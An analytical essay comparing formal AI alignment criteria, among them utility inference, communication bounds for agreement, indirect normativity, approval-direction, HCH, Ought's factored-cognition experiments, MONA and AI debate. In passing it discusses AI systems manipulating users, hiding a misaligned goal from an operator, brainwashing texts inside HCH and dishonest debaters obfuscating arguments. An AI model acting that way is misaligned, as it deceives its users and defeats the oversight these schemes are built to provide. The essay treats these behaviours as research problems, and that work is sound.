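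Ana may instead leave her circular preferences unresolved. The AI could then fall back on the weaker bound, but the agent it has to match knows no more about her ranking than the AI does, so only their prior guesses about her favour one flat over another. Or she may give a different answer every morning, in which case which flat she gets depends on the day she signs the lease. Kosoy's protocol allows for a user with poor access to her own utility function, but it has much less to offer a user who doesn't have one.

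### Scoring how much a policy looks like an agent's

The AI could also infer U without asking. Kosoy's 2023 article sketches a protocol for this called Physicalist Superimitation. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI finds the agents in it and identifies the user as the one in a short, tight causal loop with itself. It then infers her utility function from her policy as it stood before the AI began to influence her, and maximises that function. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what she wants. If the rest of the protocol works, this removes the incentive for manipulation that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

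The rest includes getting a utility function out of a policy, which requires some assumption about rationality. Kosoy supplies one through her measure of agency. An explanation of a policy consists of a goal and some starting beliefs. Its score, in bits of program length, is in essence:

(shortest policy that achieves the goal at least as well) − (shortest description of the goal and the beliefs)

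The policy's agency is the highest score that any explanation gets, and the goal in the highest-scoring explanation is the obvious candidate for what the agent wants.

Take a chess program of a million bits, and suppose that no shorter program plays as well. If the rules of chess and the aim of winning take 2,000 bits to describe, the explanation that the program wants to win scores about 998,000. Suppose we say instead that it wants to make exactly the moves it makes. Only the program itself fully achieves that goal, so the first term is a million bits, but describing the goal means describing the program, which takes another million bits, so the score is about zero. If we say it wants nothing, every policy does equally well and the first term almost vanishes. The first term also almost vanishes if we say it wants to lose and is terrible at it, since the simplest possible player would do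 no worse. So the measure rules out all three of the contrived explanations that fitted Ana perfectly.

The measure assumes that people are good at getting what they want. If a woman gambles every night but wants to stop, her evenings would therefore count as evidence that she wants to gamble. The rest of her policy, including what she would say to a friend, might outweigh that evidence.

Ana's three choices are far too little data for the measure. A ranking of three flats takes less than 3 bits to write down, about as much as the choices themselves, and switching to another programming language can change the score by more than that. The AI would have to look at her whole policy. It might find that nearly everything else she does serves some goal, such as having time for her friends, and rank the flats by that goal. It would then overrule at least one of her answers about flats because of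 how she lives otherwise. Perhaps it should, though several goals might explain her life about equally well and imply different rankings of the flats.

Even for an ideal agent, nobody has shown that the measure picks out a single goal. Kosoy's test case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises expected utility. She conjectured that if two computable utility functions give AIXI the same policy, they must be locally equivalent. Roughly, this means that near any possible history, changing one function's unit and zero point turns it into the other. She later noted that the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Until someone proves one, an AI might be unable to work out what an ideal agent wants, even with complete knowledge of what the agent would do.

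Kosoy points out a further difficulty with real users. Inferring a user's goal exactly presumably requires the user to be a perfect agent, and an AI can't improve on what a perfect agent already does. If the user is imperfect, the inferred goal will be somewhat wrong, and the error may cancel whatever the AI gains by pursuing the goal more competently. Kosoy suggests giving the AI more computing power than the user has, but whether the gain would outweigh the error is an open question.

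### Whether "aligned" presupposes a utility function

Kosoy thinks the common objection that humans have no utility function is confused. Her case for expected utility rests partly on the axioms behind it, but more on the large body of theory that uses it, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She asks critics for a better alternative, or for a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one. She also suspects that much of the research on human irrationality doesn't replicate. She would extend the theory to cover people who seem to consist of several agents, or to want different things at different times, once the simple version is well understood and clearly inadequate.

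Kosoy replies to the evidence itself that we recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. She argues that someone who learns about a bias in her own choices will change them, unless the bias is too small to bother about. Kosoy concludes that irrationality comes from limited computing power, limited information or noise, and isn't a basic fact about what people want. This seems right for many biases. But the exception makes the claim hard to test, since whenever someone doesn't change, we can say that changing wasn't worth the trouble. The argument also proves less than Kosoy needs. Ana may agree at once that her circle is a mistake and still not know which of the three answers was wrong.

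Kosoy writes that "alignment is fundamentally a normative problem". When we call an AI aligned, good or safe, we judge it by our values, so these words make sense only within a model in which we have more or less well-defined values. Likewise, debating which AI to build makes sense only if we think of ourselves as agents who choose according to those values. She compares this approximate model to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers can discuss without difficulty even though it isn't quite clear which particles belong to the sun or exactly where they are.

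I think most people would grant the first step, since an AI has to be aligned with something. But a standard can be well defined without being a utility function. Suppose Ana has no settled preference among flats A, B and C, but would rather have any of them than a windowless room at twice the rent. An AI that rents her the room is misaligned, and we can say so without ranking the three flats. Her ranking has gaps, which violates completeness, but "aligned" still has a meaning. So the argument supports assuming that people have values, but not that these values satisfy the axioms.

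The comparison with the sun also works only for some questions. Astronomers can ignore the fuzziness of the sun's centre because it is tiny compared with the distances they calculate. The inconsistency in Ana's preferences is just as negligible if we ask whether she wants a home at all, but if we ask which of the three flats she wants, it is as large as the thing we are trying to measure. An AI that used the model for the second question would get a precise answer from an approximation that no longer holds, and Kosoy's criterion includes no check that would detect this.

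### How many messages agreement takes

Questioning a user might take too long even if she fits the assumption perfectly. Aran Nayebi, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, has calculated how much communication alignment requires if we treat it as reaching agreement. Nayebi (2025) set out the framework, and *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives the bounds in their published form.

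There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states of the world. The agents may start with different beliefs about which state is real, and each has some private information. They send messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, the expected values of any two agents are within ε of each other for every objective.

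The basic version assumes that the human has unlimited computing power, never misreports, and updates perfectly on every message. It also assumes that everyone knows which states everyone else can tell apart. Nayebi grants that people aren't like this and regards the model as a best case. He argues that if agreement is hard even for ideal reasoners, it can only be harder for real ones.

His most general lower bound is that some objectives and starting beliefs require on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits, whatever protocol the agents use. With one human and one AI, the number of bits grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so agreeing on a thousand values takes a thousand times as many bits as agreeing on one. Increasing the precision by reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples the number of bits.

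A stronger bound holds for protocols in which the agents first construct a shared set of starting beliefs in a particular way, and each bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by at most a constant factor. In the worst case, such protocols need on the order of M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)) bits, where ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs started. D, the number of possible states, can be enormous. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a flat, there are 2³⁰ possible flats, or about a billion. With one objective (M = 1), two agents (N = 2) and ν = 0.1, the formula gives about 430 million bits. It leaves out an unknown constant, but if that constant were 1 and the agents exchanged one bit per second, the exchange would take nearly 14 years.

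These totals count bits sent in both directions rather than questions. If a question and its answer together take at most 100 bits, the number of questions is at least a hundredth of the total, or about 4 million here. Most of the bits come from the difference in starting beliefs, and that part disappears when ν is zero. Kosoy's criterion requires the AI to act on the user's beliefs as well as her values, so an AI that already shared most of her beliefs would have much less to ask.

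These ideal agents can always reach agreement, and Nayebi gives a procedure that takes on the order of M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. The guarantees are far worse for agents with limited computing power, who have to estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. For two agents with the same starting beliefs, one objective and very loose tolerances, his upper bound on the number of sampling and evaluation steps has about 19 trillion digits. That bound is for one protocol, and a better one might need far fewer steps. But he also proves that a large amount of sampling can be unavoidable when the agents disagree about something rare. If their beliefs differ by ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message, and for a danger that almost never arises this can be exponential in D. He recommends agreeing on a small set of values and concentrating on the states where mistakes would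 be most dangerous.

None of this undermines Kosoy's criterion as a definition, because a definition may use unlimited queries. The bounds do give reason to doubt that an AI could learn everything it needs by asking. But they describe worst cases, and learning what an ordinary tenant wants in a flat may take far fewer queries.

I think real people can sometimes make agreement easier, contrary to the claim that they can only make it harder. Agreement requires the human's and the AI's expectations to be close, regardless of whose expectations changed. A gullible user who believes whatever the AI tells her will agree with it after a single message of about log(1/ε) bits per objective, however different their beliefs were before. She needs far less communication than an ideal reasoner might need, but her agreement is no evidence that the AI is doing what she wants.

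The framework also takes the objectives as given. Ana and the AI could treat rent, journey and daylight as three objectives and agree, within any margin they like, on how every flat scores on each. The AI would still not know how much daylight she would give up for a shorter journey. They could add a fourth objective for how good each flat is overall, but that would require giving each flat a single number, which her circular preferences rule out.

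## Defining the right action by what a human would answer after long consultation

Ana can't give each flat a number that fits all her preferences, but she can still answer questions about flats, and a criterion for the right action could assume only that. A human oracle models a person as a function from questions to answers. The function may be random, for example returning A for the question "A or B?" 70% of the time. The answers need not be consistent, and the model doesn't assume that a utility function, or anything else worth calling values, underlies them.

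If an AI asks Ana which flat she wants and then rents it, the choice can be no better than one she would have made in a hurry. Between 2012 and 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed three ways to get a higher standard from the same oracle. Each defines the right action by what a person would answer if she had far more time or help than she will ever have. Nobody could carry out these consultations in full, but *What is ambitious value learning?* lists two of the three as attempts to define the behaviour we want from an AI.

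### Why answers should count for more than other behaviour

Ana's answers are only one part of her policy, which also includes the flats she visits and her complaints. Trusting the answers over the rest is a normative assumption, as Shah told the commenter who wanted to start from what people say about how their lives should go. In Shah's example, the assumption could fail because people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about.

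The commenter more or less accepts this. He wants freedom from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI change his mind safely. If he did know, he might let it, so that he wouldn't have to work out his own values. Shah agrees that the AI would then fail to infer the true utility function, but thinks it might come close enough for a great future. He also thinks trusting these answers is a better assumption than most.

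When what people say conflicts with what they do, either can be the better guide to what they want. A woman who gambles every night but says she wants to stop is probably right about herself, while a man who says he loves opera but always leaves at the interval is probably wrong. A criterion based on people's answers works well for the man only if more thought would change his answer.

Shah has also stated the assumption explicitly. Let f(r) be how good reasoner r is at moral reasoning, judged by human standards. The assumption is that we ought to do whatever the reasoner with the highest f says we ought to do. He compares this to assuming that the future will resemble the past, which nobody can prove either but which we still build into machines. The comparison is fair in that some assumption is unavoidable, but we constantly find out whether the future resembles the past, and we have no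 similar test for what we ought to do.

### A person with unlimited time and computing power

Instead of writing down an AI's values directly, designers could refer to what someone would value under ideal conditions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for this approach is *Indirect normativity*. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, turned it into a mathematical definition. As he and his readers describe it in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the definition has roughly four steps:

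1. Someone records a large amount of data about a person, such as brain scans. H is the mathematical model of a person that best explains the data.
2. H sits at a terminal connected to an idealised computer, T, which has unlimited memory and speed. A formal description of an ordinary programming language running without limits is enough to define T.
3. H works on the question of what the AI should do for as long as she likes. She can use T to create a pleasant place to work, and colleagues to work with.
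4. At the end she outputs a number, U, and the AI acts so as to make U as high as possible.

The last step works because H can use T to simulate the AI and its surroundings, and make the number depend on what the AI does. The AI can therefore affect the result of the hypothetical calculation without being able to intervene in it directly. If a simulated Ana concludes that flat C is best, she can output 1 if the AI rents C and 0 if it doesn't. She could also reward the AI for replacing itself with a different kind of system, so the designers don't have to decide in advance what form her values take.

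Ana's circular choices don't undermine this definition, because it uses only the number she gives at the end. Christiano has argued that it requires predictions of what will happen as a person reflects, but no knowledge of how her mind is organised, and that she can keep reflecting until her views have settled. Instead of assuming that Ana is consistent now, the definition assumes that she would eventually settle on something worth having. This assumption is weaker, but nobody can check it by watching her choose flats.

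The AI doesn't have to run the calculation to be guided by it. We can be fairly sure that someone with unlimited time to think would not conclude that the AI should torture people, and an AI that reasons as well as we do could infer this too. A commenter objects with a variation on step 1 in which the designers give the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short code that anyone can compute from the scans but nobody can feasibly turn back into them. If H is defined as the person whose scans produce this hash, she is still the same person and we still know what she would think of torture, but the AI could deduce nothing about her from the definition alone.

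Christiano replied that the AI could notice that people have good models of one another and use those models, or simply ask. The commenter didn't see how the AI could ask about torture when nobody knows how to define the word formally. The objection shows that an AI can have a precise definition of what it should do and still be unable to use it, but it doesn't count against the definition itself, because the hash leaves the criterion as well defined as before.

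Other objections concern H's situation. One reader imagines locking someone in a box for life with a moral question, and thinks the prisoner might become mentally ill after the first ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that someone with unlimited computing power could make herself comfortable and find company. Another worry is that she would be so comfortable that she would put off answering forever. She might also be selfish and instruct the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the people outside.

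Christiano himself raised the further problem that H would soon realise she was in a hypothetical situation, which might change her views about how much people in such situations matter. As far as he knew, the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he never claimed that it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

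Christiano's second proposal, from 2014, needs much less reflection. *Abstract approval-direction*, a later restatement, describes an AI that picks the action its human operator would rate highest upon reflection. "Upon reflection" might mean a few hours at her desk under normal conditions, which leaves much less room for her values to drift than an eternity with an infinite computer.

The operator rates actions one at a time, whereas the 2012 proposal required a judgement on the whole future. When playing chess, an AI guided by her ratings makes the moves that look good to her, even if better ones exist, so its play is limited by her ability as well as its own. The advantage is that small mistakes in the set-up should do less damage. If the operator is bored and rates everything carelessly, the AI will act carelessly, but an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to pursue that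 goal against her wishes and to hide what it was doing.

The ratings have to reflect how much better or worse each action is than the others, which is the information that utilities normally provide. Suppose the AI has to decide whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the operator knows whether the bridge is sound. If she rates the best action 1 and all others 0, the AI expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so it crosses. For the AI to take the detour, she has to rate the detour close to 1 whether or not the bridge is sound, say at 0.995, and give 0 only to driving onto a bridge that collapses. The AI then expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.995 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

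If Ana rates the three flats separately and gives A 0.6, B 0.5 and C 0.7, the AI rents C. Three numbers can always be put in order, so her circular preferences disappear, but only because nobody asked her to compare two flats. If the AI instead described each act together with the alternatives, for example "rent B when C is also free", she might rate B above C, as she does when she compares them. Whoever decides what a question has to mention therefore has some influence over which flat the AI rents.

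V(a) also depends on how the description of an action affects the person who reads it. A critic imagined an AI that shows a simulated operator every possible sequence of actions and takes the one she approves of most. The critic argued that it would find a sequence whose description brainwashes her into approving. Christiano answered that this happens only if the AI searches over whole sequences and has her rate each as a unit. If she rates single actions, the AI can only look for a single action whose description brainwashes her. He agreed that a sufficiently wide search would still find actions that she misjudges, and said that ideally the operator should be smarter than the process proposing the actions.

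### A person who consults copies of herself

A human operator will not stay smarter than the AI for long unless something makes her smarter without replacing her values. Christiano's third proposal, from 2016, would make her smarter by letting her consult copies of herself. *Humans consulting HCH* starts with a person who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question as she would if she had such a machine. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", so the name refers to itself, as the process does. Christiano called it the best precise model he had of a person's enlightened judgement, though a problematic one. Beth Barnes explained the motivation in a 2021 interview with the alignment podcast AXRP, saying that a good answer is one a person would give if she thought more and had more resources.

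Let H(q, M) be what the person answers to question q when she can consult the machine M. The definition is then

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides, so this is an equation to solve, and it may have more than one solution. If Ana responds to every question by passing it on unchanged, any answer satisfies the equation, because each copy repeats what the next one says. Limiting the number of levels removes the ambiguity. HCH₀(q) is what Ana answers alone, and HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁), so with n = 2 she can ask copies who can ask further copies, who must answer alone.

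Suppose Ana's question is "Which flat should the AI rent for me?" and there are two levels of copies of her below her. She asks three copies about rent, travel and daylight.

The copy with the travel question asks two further copies how long each journey takes at eight in the morning and how many days a week Ana will travel. They look these up and answer that the journey takes 20 minutes from B and 40 from A or C, and that she will travel four days a week. Over 46 working weeks, B therefore saves 2 × 20 × 4 × 46 = 7,360 minutes, and the copy reports "about 120 hours a year". The copy with the rent question reports that A costs 1,200 euros a year less than B. The copy with the daylight question finds that C's living room gets sun in the afternoon, and reports that Ana would be home to enjoy it three days a week.

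Ana used to prefer A to B because she considered only the rent. She now sees that choosing A means giving up her free time for about 10 euros an hour, so she prefers B. If her other two preferences stay the same, she ranks the options B, C, A, and her preferences are no longer circular. No one else had to decide which of her three original answers was the mistake.

This works because her circular preferences came from judging each pair by a single feature. Without such a cause, the copies would have the same circular preferences, and adding copies would make the pattern stronger. For example, if each copy picks B over C 60% of the time, a majority of 101 copies answering independently picks B about 98% of the time.

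Supporters of HCH have used a similar case to show what it could do. Someone choosing where to buy a house sends a copy of themselves to study each aspect of every neighbourhood, other copies combine the findings, and a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons picks the best neighbourhood. Ana's majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever option sits out the first comparison wins the tournament. Ana could notice this and ask copies how to break the tie, but the rule she gets is again one of her answers, and it may depend on how she put the question.

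Since nobody can produce thousands of copies of Ana, Christiano suggested approximating HCH with machine learning. An AI first learns to predict what she would answer alone. A second version then learns to predict what she would answer when she can consult the first, and so on. This is the basis of a training scheme called iterated distillation and amplification. Each level needs a new round of training, so the scheme can't reach the infinite version of HCH. Errors in one round can also carry over into the next.

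### Whether small questions add up to a good answer

HCH gives good answers only if people can split hard questions into parts that one person can answer in a limited time. This assumption, the factored cognition hypothesis, is least plausible when understanding the question takes longer than each person has. If each person has one day and can put ten questions to the next level, a tree with ten levels contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or 3 million years of work. One optimist guessed that this would be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass on references to material they hadn't read, but a sceptic pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

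Errors must also not build up as answers pass up the tree. A tree with ten questions per person and two levels below the first person contains 111 people. If each has a 1% chance of an independent mistake and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 33% of the time. If three copies answer each question and the majority answer is used, the chance of a mistake falls to 0.03% per question, and the final answer is right about 97% of the time. Voting doesn't help against a systematic error, because all the copies are the same person and make the same error.

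The research organisation Ought tested factored cognition directly. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, the experiments used human participants and no machine learning, and aimed to learn whether alignment schemes such as iterated distillation and amplification could work. In the experiment that Ought (2020) described most fully, participants judged arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step.

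The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step of an argument at a time. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought ran the procedure at three depths: the bare claim, the claim with quotations, and the claim with subclaims and quotations.

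| What the judges worked from | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

About half the claims were true, so rejecting everything would have scored 51% in the last column. The arguments scored higher than that, so they helped, but Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data, to keep false claims out. With another passing mark, the deepest arguments scored only 55%. Ought also says the results don't show whether the second and third rows differ. That comparison matters most for HCH, which depends on deeper trees being better.

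Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they tended to believe claims, including false ones. Ought examined nine false claims that were accepted at one setting and found that in eight cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Each subclaim seemed to fit, but none mentioned a feeling about the film's politics. The reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history had spread. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which could not show the judges that evidence was missing.

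The procedure also rejected 12 true claims at this setting. In half of these cases the evidence was indirect or ambiguous, for example when a reviewer conveyed admiration over a whole paragraph but not in any single sentence. Much of what Ana knows about a flat may be like this. She may like the feel of the place but be unable to break that down into answers about rent, travel and light.

A rough calculation shows how quickly errors could build up. The deepest trees had 4.2 steps on average, and the procedure accepted 42% of true claims. If the steps were independent, each sound step would have passed about 81% of the time. One more level of the same shape would bring the number of steps to about 14, and at the same pass rate only 5% of true claims would be accepted. Ought hoped that deeper trees would make each step easier and so raise the pass rate, and expected five levels to eventually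 do better than two, but this experiment couldn't test that. It also used claims whose answers an expert could look up, which isn't possible for the question of which flat Ana should want.

Ought later moved to language models and published a software library for dividing up tasks among them. In another proposal, called debate, a person judges a dispute between two AIs instead of assembling the answer herself.

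### Manipulation inside the tree

Even if every question can be split neatly into smaller ones, the person at the top has to read what the copies write. A critic of HCH suggested that it might contain a universal answer, a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as her answer. If every copy returns that text, the result is a legitimate solution to the equation HCH(q) = H(q, HCH). Christiano accepted that the equation can have bad solutions when the chain of questions never ends. He added that someone has to rule them out, rather than count on a method to find the right solution by luck.

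Limiting the number of levels makes the solution unique but not safe. Among the 1.1 billion people in the ten-level tree, something that happens to one person in a million happens about 1,100 times. One of these people might find an argument that is wrong but irresistible. The person above her would believe it and pass it on, and so would everyone further up, since they all share the weakness that made it irresistible.

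Ana could protect herself by refusing to read anything longer than a sentence, or by asking only for numbers. Christiano recognized that the more guarded a person is, the more likely the result is to reflect her interests, but the less the system can do. He left open whether a prudent person could avoid this tradeoff, and expected good results only if the person was suitably prudent and wise. That is a substantial assumption about the human, and the criterion began with none. A commenter on the 2012 proposal noted in effect that a village fool is also a function from questions to answers, and consulting a billion copies of him might not help.

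### An endpoint that depends on the starting point

Two people who reflect for a very long time may end up with different values, and so may the same person if she starts on a different day. In the 2012 proposal, H's first decisions about her surroundings affect all her later ones, so a small difference at the start could grow into a large one. The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* gives a more ordinary example, in which someone who hears only one of two convincing moral arguments may end up with different life goals than if she had heard only the other. Shah thinks this is broadly correct.

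A commenter there hopes that, as long as nobody is deliberately steering him, the order of arguments will rarely decide whether something matters greatly or not at all. He also hopes that his possible endpoints will cluster around what he cares about most now, and he doubts that undetermined values are necessarily bad. This seems sensible for Ana's flats. If Monday's Ana would end up with B and Friday's Ana with C, either flat is probably fine, and the criterion only needs to rule out the windowless room. When the stakes are higher, "aligned with Ana" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whether Monday's or Friday's Ana is meant.

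Christiano's answer was to keep each step of reflection short. A few hours at a desk are close to ordinary life, so a person's thinking is less likely to take an unexpected turn. Later steps may involve stranger and more powerful overseers, but each change is small, and the person approves it with the help of the previous overseer. Small steps are easier to predict and check, but together they can still take her far in a direction she would have rejected at the outset, even if she approves each one.

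### Later uses of the idea

Christiano returned to indirect normativity in 2021, in a report on eliciting latent knowledge that he wrote with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The report is mainly about how to make an AI say honestly what it knows, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault when a thief may have tampered with the cameras. It also sketches how honest answers to such questions could help define a goal. People would leave the judgement of a possible future to versions of themselves who had had a little longer to think, and those versions would pass it on to others who had had longer still. The AI would have to say truthfully whether the people doing the thinking were safe and free from interference. Its answers would then mostly concern people's circumstances, and the people would make the value judgements. The proposal would still need a definition of interference.

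MONA, a training method that David Lindner discussed in an interview with AXRP (2025), uses approval of single actions. It gives an AI two rewards at every step. One measures how well the AI has done at the task so far, and is often zero until there is a result. The other is a person's approval, or a stand-in for it, and reflects how much sense the step makes in the long run. The AI is trained to maximise the sum of the two at each step separately, so it doesn't learn to take a step to get a later reward.

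Suppose an AI writes Ana a summary of the three flats, then rents the one she picks, and she rates how happy she is at the end. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a summary that talked her out of caring about daylight could be rewarded if it led to a higher rating. Under MONA, the reward for the summary has to be based on the summary itself, so someone judging whether it was a sensible step could object. This protection depends on the quality of that judgement, which people make in the time they have or a model makes on their behalf, whereas Christiano's V(a) refers to what they would think upon reflection.

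## Debate: a human who only judges short questions

In HCH, Ana divides a hard question into easier ones. In a debate, two AIs divide the question, and she only has to judge the small point on which they finally disagree. As an alignment criterion, debate defines the right answer as the one that an AI can defend before a human judge against the best possible objections. The judge doesn't need to have a utility function or understand the whole question.

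### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and then a human decides which of them gave the most useful true information. One AI's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the AIs by having them play against copies of themselves, which is how programs became better than people at Go. After training, an AI can answer without a debate.

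Suppose a woman is judging a debate between two AIs about where she should go on holiday. The first AI says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one AI has nothing left to say that would change her mind. Her feeling certain isn't enough to end it, because she may have been certain of Bali before anyone mentioned the passport. An AI loses if it abandons its first answer, for example by switching to Hawaii halfway through.

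The debate therefore follows a single line through a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read. If both AIs always make their best move, that line is evidence of which answer the whole tree supports, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence of which opening was better. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think has to be tested by experiment in each setting.

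"AI safety via debate" tested the method with an image classifier as the judge instead of a human. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two competing AIs, which couldn't fake the pixels they revealed. The competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The paper says that debate needs evidence that can't be faked, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin.

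### What a judge of small steps could settle

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A computer can solve problems in the class P in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP that quickly, though finding one may take much longer. PSPACE, which is thought to be far larger, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

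Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time program H. Alone, H can answer questions in P. If one AI proposes a solution x and H checks it, H can answer questions in NP. If a second AI may reply with y, the first can win on a question q when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) is "yes" for every y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". They prove that with a polynomial number of turns and optimal play, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, given a suitable polynomial-time judge.

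For example, two AIs might debate how many prime numbers lie below some 100-digit number. The first AI gives a count for the whole range and another for its lower half. If the count for the whole range is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the second AI says which. The first AI then splits that half, and they repeat the process until, after about 330 rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract counts and check whether that number is prime.

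The judge does not need to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if a circuit with s gates can solve a problem, a judge can settle a debate about it by inspecting at most log(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is no more than 23 bits.

Irving and colleagues describe the connection with PSPACE as an analogy. In their proof, the AIs have unlimited computing power and the judge is chosen to suit the problem. We can't choose the judge this way in a criterion for Ana, because the judge has to be Ana or someone acting for her.

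### A judge whose answers vary

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power and required both the AIs and the judge to be efficient. They also allowed for a judge who answers inconsistently. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the human in this model is a random human oracle, whose answers are independent even when the question is the same.

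The debate is meant to settle what a procedure M would output. M is a set of instructions that consults the human at various points and would take too long to run in full. The correct answer is "yes" if M would output "yes" more than two thirds of the time, and "no" if it would do so less than one third of the time. M must also be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if none of the human's probabilities changes by more than δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by at most K·δ.

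One AI, the proposer, defends an answer, and another, the critic, attacks it. At each step of M, the proposer states the probability that the next bit is a 1. The critic either accepts this, and the AIs draw the bit and go on, or stops the debate and objects. The judge then checks only the disputed step, by sampling it many times and comparing the frequency with the stated probability. By the theorem, an honest proposer wins at least two thirds of the time against any opponent when the true answer is "yes", and an honest critic has a matching guarantee when it is "no".

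The number of samples depends on K and not on the length of M, but it is still large. With K = 1, Holland and colleagues' formula gives about 20 million. No person can answer the same question afresh 20 million times, so the judge's work, though bounded by the theorem, is still impractical for a human.

The proposer must also write out the complete argument, down to the steps that a human can check. If the question is whether a large program works, the proposer must document every part of it in advance, even though the critic might doubt only one function.

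### Obfuscated arguments and stability

An AI could avoid writing everything out by dividing its claim into subclaims and expanding only the one that the critic disputes. But this allows obfuscated arguments, in which both AIs know there is a flaw but neither can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Beth Barnes. Take a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows this is false for at least one interval but has to guess which. Obfuscated arguments also arose unplanned in earlier experiments.

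In the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed, the critic no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The proposer divides its claim into subclaims.
2. The critic estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The proposer picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.
4. At the bottom, a human judges a simple question. The proposer is paid in proportion to the critic's error, provided that it got the direction right.

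If one of ten subclaims is false and neither AI can tell which, the critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. The proposer will probably pick a true one, for which the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer obfuscates again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so the proposer gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. The full protocol also rewards the proposer when the critic's estimates at different levels are inconsistent.

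The theorem shows that an honest proposer can secure a positive expected reward against any critic if the proposer can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. It also shows that for any dishonest proposer, there is a critic with more computing power that keeps the proposer's average reward low unless the proposer usually gives correct answers. Training both AIs to maximise reward should therefore lead to correct answers on nearly all questions. The critic may need far more computing power when there are many subclaims, because its work grows with 2 to the power of three times their number, which is a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

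Stability limits how much the conclusion may depend on any one subclaim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ·ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors occur together. Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug support it. If two thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 do, one wrong study is enough, so ρ is 50. An argument that needs all q of its subclaims, like the one about intervals, has a ρ of q.

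The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments because their conclusions depend sensitively on many imprecise judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to err, since people should distrust such conclusions. Their original definition of stability contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and they published a corrected version in July 2026.

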